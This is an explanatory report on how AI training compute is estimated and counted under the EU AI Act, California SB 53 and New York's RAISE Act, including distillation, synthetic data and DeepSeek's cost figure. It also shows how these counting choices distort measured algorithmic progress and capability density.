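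Generation causes the opposite problem for the hardware-based method. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches many numbers from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed then becomes the main limit, so utilisation drops. Suppose a developer spends half its chip-hours on training at 40% utilisation and half on generation at 10%. The average is 25%, so applying the training figure to all the hours would overstate the total by 60%. A provider therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for each phase.

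### The EU's 30% tolerance

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers can estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the true amount is within 30% of the estimate they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2 August 2026).

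A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25, may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Any reported figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total on either side of the threshold. Because the tolerance doesn't raise the threshold, a provider can estimate in good faith, follow the guidelines and still report a figure below it when the true total is above it.

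The differences between conventions are smaller than this margin. If DeepSeek had trained the same model on three times as many tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND, 1.11 × 10^25 if the attention operations the model needs were included, and 1.24 × 10^25 if attention were counted for all pairs of tokens. All three totals are within 30% of one another, but only the first is below the threshold. A provider who wanted to avoid the additional duties could choose 6ND without reporting anything false, though the documentation would show the choice. The Commission could prevent this by specifying which attention operations count.

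A guess at utilisation, by contrast, can easily be off by the whole margin. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. For DeepSeek-V3, that would give 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak, 28% above DeepSeek's own figure. For Llama 3 70B, it would give a total about 80% above the 6ND figure.

One of the Commission's examples is probably much further off. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By 6PD, that much compute would have required about 110 trillion training tokens, three times the highest token count in the other examples. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the hours included other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. The figure has no legal consequence by itself, but it shows why providers should calculate the total both ways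 when they can.

### Checking a reported total

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both calculations and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. Smaller gaps prove little, because earlier research found that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of 2. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's database, the typical difference was a factor of 1.4. The comparison can expose a provider who reports a tenth of the true compute, but it can't establish whether an estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

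Comparing the two methods also works only if the utilisation figure is not derived from the token count. A developer who hid half of its training tokens could also halve the utilisation it reported, and the two methods would still agree. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean claiming 19% of the 16-bit peak, slightly below the usual range. A regulator might question that figure, but a badly run cluster could have the same utilisation.

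Better evidence comes from outside the developer's accounts. Electricity use gives an estimate of chip-hours, and cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Both mainly give an upper bound on the total. They are also limited in practice because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can divide a run among several cloud companies, and some developers own the cloud they use. Detailed chip logs would give more information, but with 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages.

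They prefer the hardware-based method for regulation overall because it is simple, covers every training technique and reveals less about a model's design. This works well for most runs, since a regulator can often clear a small run using only its chip-hours and the chips' peak speed at the precision used. For a run near 10^25 FLOP, the regulator also needs the active parameters, the token count and the lengths of the training texts, the details developers are least willing to share.

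## Which development work the compute total includes

Even when the operations in each run are counted exactly, a reported total for "training compute" can include or omit much of the work behind a model. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs many small experiments and abandons some larger ones. It may also generate part of the training data with another model, and it follows pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

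The choice of which development work to count matters more now than it did when the EU AI Act was being drafted. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which rules for counting compute often leave out.

### A small student and its large teacher

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of them. The teacher had itself trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes 2:

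| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Generating text with the teacher | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |

The total grows 15-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the student is the same model throughout.

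Including the teacher's training raises the student's total above the teacher's own 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the student is probably the weaker model. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then cover the student but not the teacher.

The developer could divide the teacher's training compute among all its students. With ten similar students, each would have a total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But the total for a student already on sale would fall every time the developer trained another student from the same teacher.

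Leaving the teacher out, by contrast, can make the total too low. A developer could train a very large model, keep it private, and sell only students whose reported compute is small. The students' abilities would depend heavily on a training run that none of their totals include.

### Where the line can go

The narrowest boundary includes only the operations that directly changed the model's parameters. The European Commission uses it for general-purpose models that don't pose a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. To decide whether a model poses such a risk, the Commission uses a broader "cumulative" total, which includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the teacher's text is private, the student therefore has two training compute figures under the same guidelines, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP within the narrow boundary and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the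 cumulative total.

The broader total comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Taken literally, this rule would include the teacher model's training and every useful experiment, so the Commission added a list of exemptions.

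An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), relied more on timing and left out activities before the large pretraining run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good settings. A start date is easy to check, but it gives developers a reason to move work ahead of it. The final guidelines instead base inclusion on how the compute contributed to the model. They exempt compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", including research that led to more efficient training.

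In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues proposed a different test, which counts an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. When a model learns from its own answers during reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate them counts, because those answers would be much less useful for training a different model. The compute used to generate text with a separate teacher model doesn't count, because any developer could train on that text, as they could on text that people wrote.

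This test is hard to apply consistently to distillation. Instead of writing text, a teacher can provide soft labels, which are its probabilities for every possible next token. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce them. If the teacher in the example labelled all 15 trillion tokens, that would add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while writing 5 trillion tokens of text would add nothing. But a teacher with fixed weights gives the same labels for a given text regardless of the student's state. A developer could save the labels and use them for another student with the same tokenizer, so by the reuse argument they should be exempt too. The test works better when the teacher grades answers that the student has just written.

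### What the written rules count

The Frontier Model Forum published guidance in 2024 under the title Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*. California's SB 53 followed in 2025. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The table compares both with the EU guidelines and the proposal by Erben and colleagues:

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | EU guidelines (cumulative total) | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
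|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included by implication | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | No rule | Included, with discarded samples | No rule | Excluded if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | No rule | Excluded | No rule | Excluded if reusable |
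| Training a teacher | No rule | Excluded | No rule | Excluded |
| Training a reward model | No rule | Excluded | No rule | Usually excluded |
| Exploratory experiments and discarded versions | Excluded | Excluded if they only taught people something | No rule | Excluded |
| Earlier training of reused parameters | Included if the combined model trains further | Included | Included when a developer modifies an earlier model | Partly included |

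The student's compute total is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU guidelines and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP under the proposal by Erben and colleagues. The Forum's guidance and SB 53 most naturally give the lower figure too, since neither mentions synthetic data. None of the four clearly requires the developer to include the teacher's training, which is by far the largest item.

The other detailed proposal is the *Practical Principles* of Casper and colleagues. They object to exempting recomputation because developers could shift compute into any exempt category. This objection is much stronger for teacher models, since a developer can improve a student model by using more compute on its teacher.

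Casper and colleagues also want to avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks. The EU guidelines partly address this by leaving evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) out of the compute total, but they still count safety training. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more capable.

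SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. Post-training counts, so a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, above the law's threshold of 10^26. It is unclear whether "original training run" includes the compute used to generate data for that run.

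New York briefly tried to cover distilled models directly. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. This rule avoided having to decide how much of the teacher's training compute to attribute to the student, because it covered the student based on its origin, whatever the student's own compute total.

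The dollar limit would have caused a new counting problem, because the same student could fall on either side of it depending on how fully the chips were used. Suppose the teacher in the example had qualified as a frontier model. Training the student and generating its data on Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour would cost about $2.4 million at 40% utilisation. If generation ran at 10%, the total would be about $6.6 million.

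New York never applied the clause. In March 2026 the state removed it and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect in January 2027. The state's financial regulator will then have broad rulemaking powers, so it may be able to clarify how developers should count synthetic data.

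### Reused parameters and helper models

Under the EU guidelines, a new model's compute total includes the compute used to train an earlier large model if the developer builds the new model from the earlier one's parameters, but not if the developer trains it on text the earlier model generated.

Suppose the developer prunes the 100-billion-parameter teacher to 8 billion parameters and trains the result on another trillion tokens. The new training takes only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the total is about 9.0 × 10^24 because it includes the teacher's own training. The student trained on the teacher's text has a total of 1.7 × 10^24. Both models got their abilities from the same teacher, but the pruned model has the larger total even though it took far less new computation.

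The difference has a practical basis, since copied parameters come from an identifiable training run, while text may come from several models and be handled by many parties. Still, the rule makes distillation appear to use less compute than reusing parameters, so a developer close to a threshold could choose distillation to stay under it.

Adding up the compute behind reused parameters can also overstate what a model can do. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. Their compute adds up to 10^26 FLOP, but the combination is unlikely to be as capable as a single model trained with that much compute. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component's compute, but acknowledge that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For models merged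 by averaging their parameters, they would count any shared earlier training once and add the separate training of each version.

Reinforcement learning often needs helper models too. A reward model scores the main model's answers, and in some methods a value function learns to predict those scores. The EU guidelines exempt the training of both. If the value function is as large as the main model and trains on the same tokens, training it adds 6 operations per parameter for each token to the 8 that the main model needs, so 43% of the compute for the two models is exempt.

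This matters little when reinforcement learning is a small part of the total, but much more when it uses as much compute as pretraining. Fine-tuning was a small part of the total for Llama 3. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter version on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pretraining compute.

### Tracing synthetic data

Companies objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data when the Commission consulted them in 2025. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that there is "no direct connection" between that compute and the data in the final training mix. Developers usually filter a synthetic dataset, mix it with other sources and drop some of it. The paper concludes that they can't isolate the compute behind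 the part they keep.

The Commission's final rule makes most of that tracing unnecessary because a provider counts all the samples it generated to make the dataset, including those it discarded. It needs only the number of tokens generated and the active parameters of the model that generated them. The consultation draft had also allowed reasonable estimates when a provider lacked precise information, as long as it documented its method. The position paper itself says that providers will already have to track training compute to work out their energy use.

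Counting discarded samples can greatly increase the total. In the example, the developer used all 5 trillion tokens that the teacher generated. If it had kept only one token in five and still needed 5 trillion, generation would have taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 5.7 × 10^24. If it had kept fewer than about one in nine, the total would have passed 10^25. A developer could therefore train two students on datasets of equal size and quality and report very different totals because one teacher had to generate more samples.

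The objection is stronger when the data comes from someone else. A company that buys a dataset may not know how large the teacher was or how many samples the seller rejected. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models on preferences between answers. Its creators used 17 models, many of which were closed and had unpublished compute. If a provider knew the teacher's size only to within a factor of two either way, the student's total would be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a much wider range than the 30% margin the Commission allows.

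The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This reason makes sense for a developer that collects web pages without knowing who or what wrote them, but less sense for the developer that generated the data and knows where it came from. By publishing the 5 trillion tokens, the student's developer could cut its total from 1.7 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP without changing the model.

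The line between discarded data and a failed experiment is also unclear. The guidelines include rejected samples but exempt "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". Suppose the teacher generates two collections of 5 trillion tokens, and the developer tests both on small models, and then trains the student on the better one. The developer could defend a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by classing the rejected collection as a failed experiment, or 2.7 × 10^24 by classing it as discarded data.

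The same dataset may also be used to train several models. The guidelines have no rule for dividing the compute used to create it among them, so the natural reading is that each model's total includes all of it. This is reasonable for judging one model, since each learned from the whole dataset. But adding up the totals to estimate a company's overall compute would count the same work several times.

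### Experiments and discarded runs

Developers test ideas on small models before a large run, and much of this work contributes no parameters to the final model. The Forum excludes discarded branches from the compute total because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues regard these branches as part of the field's general progress. If one experiment improved every later model, there would be no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

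Final training runs use a minority of companies' research compute, so a developer's total for a released model can be correct under all of these rules and still leave out most of the compute that led to the model.

The Commission isn't entirely consistent about selection. It counts rejected samples because generating them was necessary to find the good ones. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that trains ten complete versions of a model and releases the best. All ten runs were necessary to find it, yet nine look like discarded experiments and so could be left out of the total. If each run took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer could report 2 × 10^24 after using 2 × 10^25.

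Still, counting only the released version makes the compute total a better guide to what the model can do. Ten similar runs usually produce similar models, so the best of them is far less capable than a model trained with ten times the compute. Synthetic samples are different because their quality can vary widely, and careful selection changes what the student model learns.

The phrase "only through lessons learnt by humans" may become harder to apply as developers automate more of their research. Suppose a program trains 500 small models on different mixtures of data and automatically uses the best mixture for the main run. The compute used to train the small models might count under the general rule, because no person had to learn anything from the results. It would be exempt if an engineer read the same results and chose the same mixture, even though the amount of compute and the final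 model would be identical.

Interrupted runs cause a smaller version of the problem. When training goes wrong, engineers often return to a saved copy of the model, which discards the work done since that copy was saved. A count based on parameters and tokens normally omits the discarded work, but chip-hours include it unless the developer subtracts it. If a run lost 10% of its chip time this way, the hardware-based total would be 11% higher than the total for the work that was kept.

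### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In early 2025, a dispute over this boundary reached the general public. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, gave the cost of training the model as $5.576 million. The calculation multiplied chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
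| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a system to measure its effect. The EU later adopted a similar boundary, which also leaves out exploratory research.

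The figure became famous a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news reports gave about $6 million as the cost of developing R1, or of building a rival to ChatGPT, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI might need fewer chips than they had expected.

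The reports had attributed V3's cost to R1, but that cost didn't include the reinforcement learning that produced R1. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. DeepSeek later gave a lower figure of 147,000 chip-hours, which is 5% of the combined total for V3 and R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $294,000, so adding it would hardly have changed the reported cost.

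Comparing DeepSeek's figure with other companies' spending was a much larger mistake. Dario Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few tens of millions of dollars, also refers to training a single model. If that means $30 million to $80 million, Anthropic's model cost 5 to 14 times as much as V3. That gap is large, but far smaller than the one between $6 million and several billion. The billions went to data centres, experiments and services for customers, none of which DeepSeek's figure includes.

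DeepSeek's report describes some of the research that its compute total excluded. In one of its tests of 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion total parameters on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit. If the model had 21 billion active parameters, as the similar DeepSeek-V2 did, the two runs took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of V3's pretraining compute by 6ND.

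The $5.6 million rental price covers about two months' use of 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek also needed access to chips before and after that run. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but the same chips could train other models and serve customers, so that total can't all be counted as the cost of V3. The rental price also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data.

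DeepSeek's figure is a good estimate of the cost of repeating the run at that rental price with the design, data and software already in hand. A company starting without them would also have to pay for the experiments that DeepSeek left out of the figure.

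## How counting choices change measured efficiency and progress

A developer can claim better methods than its rivals if it gets the same result with less compute. The usual measure is a ratio between two models that perform equally well:

efficiency gain = compute of the older model / compute of the newer model

If the older model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the newer one took 10^24, the measured efficiency gain is tenfold. If the newer model learned from a teacher and an analyst counts 4 × 10^24 FLOP of teacher compute, its total rises to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the measured gain falls to twofold, though neither model has changed.

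The measured efficiency of a distilled model can depend heavily on whether its teacher's training compute is counted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training gives an efficiency gain of about 33-fold, ignoring the small loss in performance. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which eliminates the gain. The 33-fold figure is right for a developer who already has BERT and wants to distill it, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a way to train such a model from scratch with less compute.

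A wasteful baseline also makes the measured efficiency gain larger. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what Gopher used, by training a smaller model on more text. A company that did this today could report a nearly fourfold gain over Gopher using only methods known in 2022.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

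Algorithmic progress is the same ratio tracked over several years and many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated it from models published between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) used benchmark scores instead of loss. The newest figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which averaged four earlier results.

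| Study | Evidence | Compute figures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models | 6ND from published counts | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | New training runs on small models | Own runs, extended to frontier scale | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Totals for final training runs | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
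| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Half the weight on prices of using models | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

In their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula with an added term for the year, so that the same parameters and tokens count for more in a later model. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They had collected more than 400 models but had to exclude many that lacked a parameter count, a dataset size or other data the fit needed. Excluding these models does not bias the result if they were typical, but it understates the rate of progress if the developers who withheld figures were also the most efficient.

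An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor doesn't affect this rate, but an error that grows over time does. If published figures had understated compute by a further 10% each year, true progress would have been 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

Vocabulary tables could have caused an error of this kind. Models tested on WikiText-103, one of the three text collections in the study, typically had a vocabulary of about 268,000 words. At a width of 1,024, a table for that vocabulary has 274 million parameters, and 6ND counts all of them even if the model only looks up rows. If such tables were more common in older models, the estimates overstate how much compute those models used and how fast progress has been. Ho and colleagues checked the effect of vocabulary size on loss, which changed the halving time only to 8.0 months, but that check doesn't correct the compute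 estimates.

The choice of target model had a larger effect. Measured directly, the compute later models needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, also from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. These rates, from the same collection of models, equal efficiency gains of 4.1-fold and 1.7-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew how much compute each run used. They removed modern techniques from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements can therefore greatly overstate the total.

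A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. Most of the difference depends on scale. The transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as the target loss fell, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that lead to 352-fold at the compute of notable 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012.

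The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. In a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by 63% a year. The gain over a dense transformer stays at twofold throughout, so by that measure there is no progress.

Errors in estimates of frontier compute matter more here than in the 2024 study. The small runs have known compute, but extending the results to 2023 requires outside estimates of how much compute real models used. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it grew 4.1-fold a year. The lead over the LSTM grows by 63% when compute grows 4.1-fold, so it rises roughly as C^0.35, where C is compute. If the compute estimates for 2023 were three times too high, the estimated lead would be about 1.5 times too high.

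Their total also leaves out gains from better training data, because they considered the available estimates too uncertain. Patel and Han later found that data contributed a 12-fold gain, which suggests that this omission is large, although their experiments were also small.

### What uncounted compute does to the estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the rise in capability left over after accounting for training compute. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way. If a developer leaves some compute out of its total, the capability gained from that compute is counted as algorithmic progress. McCandlish's claim that many of Claude's recent gains come from better algorithms is therefore hard to assess without knowing what Anthropic's compute totals include.

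In the 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues put all the models on one capability scale and used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithms. This residual was sensitive to the choice of family. The estimated gain was 5-fold a year with the first Llama family, 4-fold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1.

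Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because teacher compute and large amounts of synthetic data could distort the result. But researchers can exclude only the models they know were distilled. An undisclosed teacher would make the small models in a family look too good for their compute. Extra compute would then seem to add little capability, and the method would overestimate how much algorithms contributed. Llama 3.1 shows this pattern. Ho and colleagues knew of no distillation in that family and couldn't explain the result, so they trusted it less than the other two.

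The central estimate of 6-fold is cited more widely than its range of 1- to 50-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites "about 6× per year", though it warns that estimates of such growth rates are very uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its rate from an older study (2024).

Tadepalli gave half the weight to a study of prices, in which the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open-weight models fell 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli divided the other half equally among the 2024 estimate for language models, a rate of 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach's gain that doesn't depend on scale, which is only about 1.1-fold a year.

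That last part comes from an earlier version of Gundlach's study, in which the total gain was 6,930-fold. The revised total is about half that, but the part that doesn't depend on scale is still 2.6-fold over the whole period, so the average doesn't change. Using the whole revised gain instead would raise the average from 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

This difference matters for Tadepalli's question of whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. One condition is that efficiency grows faster than research effort, which has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The central estimate of efficiency growth, 2.5-fold a year, barely meets this condition. If a counting convention overstated the annual gain by just over 6%, the condition would not be met.

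### Capability per parameter

Models seem to improve much faster per parameter than per FLOP. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a reference model would match its benchmark score. To estimate it, small reference models of six sizes were trained and used to fit a formula that predicts loss on benchmark answers from model size and the amount of training text. Stronger models were then used to relate loss to benchmark scores. The final calculation always assumes that the reference model is trained on 1 trillion tokens.

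Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or an 11-fold rise each year, for the published version of the study. That version covers 51 models and the period from February 2023 to April 2025.

Density doesn't account for how much text the tested model was trained on, so a developer can raise it by training longer. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as one with about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be about 10 without any improvement in method, yet its training would be less efficient, taking 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP compared with 4.9 × 10^23 for the larger model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that more and better data explain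 much of the trend. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Density is still useful to someone running the model, since the 8-billion-parameter version is much cheaper to use. The law is misleading when people treat it as a measure of how quickly training methods improve.

Density also excludes teacher compute. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, all but one had lower density than the original. They suspected that developers hadn't trained the small models for long enough. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, a distilled model with a density of about 3, among the highest in the study. It matters because the law follows the highest density at each date, not the average.

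The choice of parameter count can change density much more. The sizes listed for the reference models exactly match the number of weights in their layers, so Xiao and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables. Doing the same for Gemma 3 270M would count only 100 million of its 270 million parameters and make it 2.7 times as dense. Counting only the 6 billion active parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, instead of all 180 billion, would make it 30 times as dense, which is equivalent to about 17 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months.

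The densing law also depends on which capability the benchmarks test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, chosen so that a model couldn't work out the answers by reasoning. If the law applied to such facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models it rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. Newer small models reason better than older ones of the same size, but they don't seem to store more facts.

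Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained 41%. This supports using total parameters to compare how much models know.

### Compute used at answering time

Xiao and colleagues suggested that density should eventually be calculated from the operations needed to produce an answer instead of the number of parameters. Reasoning models strengthen this case because they write out long working before they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens and 4 × 10^15 to write 20,000. The longer working can raise the model's score, but the training total doesn't include that compute.

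Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model set to use a lot of computation per answer:

| | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 50% | 95% |

By one estimate, o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is only Epoch AI's best guess.

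On a chart of scores against training compute, o1 would appear almost directly above GPT-4o, and readers would see a large jump in efficiency. On the 2025 benchmark study's capability scale, GPT-4o has a score of 1.77 and o1-high has 2.28. At the study's average relation between capability and compute, GPT-4o would have needed about 21 times its training compute to reach o1-high's score. If o1 used 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, its apparent efficiency gain is about 19-fold.

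Part of that gain comes from training, since GPT-4o probably couldn't have matched o1 just by writing longer answers. The rest comes from extra computation, which OpenAI or its customers pay for every time o1 answers a question. Epoch AI concludes that reasoning training raises capability far more per operation than further pretraining does. The comparison only partly supports that conclusion, because o1-high differs from GPT-4o in both training and compute per answer.

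The extra compute a model uses to answer can eventually cancel out the compute saved in training. Suppose a conventional model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^14 per answer, while an equally good reasoning model takes 10^25 to train and 4 × 10^15 per answer. Measured by training compute, the reasoning model is ten times as efficient. After about 23 billion answers each, the two models have used the same total compute. A service giving a billion answers a day would reach that point in just over three weeks.

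Developers can also spend more on training to make answers cheaper, as Meta did when it trained its smaller Llama 3 models for longer than was compute-optimal. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to answer by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Such models look inefficient on a chart of training compute but look like progress in a study of prices. The price study behind half of Tadepalli's average subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware, but not the savings from longer training.

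Long-run capability trends mix models given different amounts of compute for answering. Ho and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 2.22 with an allowance of 64,000 thinking tokens and Claude Opus 4 a score of 2.26 with 16,000. A chart of capability scores alone would show them as nearly equal, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the allowance.

This may help explain why progress seemed to accelerate in 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 capability units per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Greater use of answering compute can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated speed-up came several months before the first reasoning models.

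### When omissions change the trend

If every developer leaves out the same kinds of compute, it might seem that the omissions affect only the level of each estimate and not the trend. A simple formula shows when this is true:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − old omitted share) / (1 − new omitted share)

The omitted share is the fraction of a model's full compute that its reported total leaves out. If this share is the same for both models, whether 20% or 60%, its effect cancels and the measured gain is correct. In the example at the start of this section, the omitted share was zero for the older model and 80% for the newer one, so a twofold gain was measured as tenfold.

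Reinforcement learning has recently increased the share of training compute that pretraining-only counts omit. Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, the rate mentioned earlier, while pretraining grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range. Counting only pretraining would overstate the efficiency gain by 35% after eight months and by a factor of 3.2 after a year, enough to make a year with no algorithmic progress look like one with fairly good progress.

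Once reasoning training is a stable share of the total, the measured trend returns to the true rate, but comparisons with models from before the change remain wrong.

Counting post-training solves this problem but leaves others. Epoch AI's compute estimates include post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, so leaving it out overstates the model's efficiency by about 25%, though Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case. Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model can cause a much larger error. This could affect comparisons with the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models, which Meta trained using a larger model, Behemoth, as a teacher.

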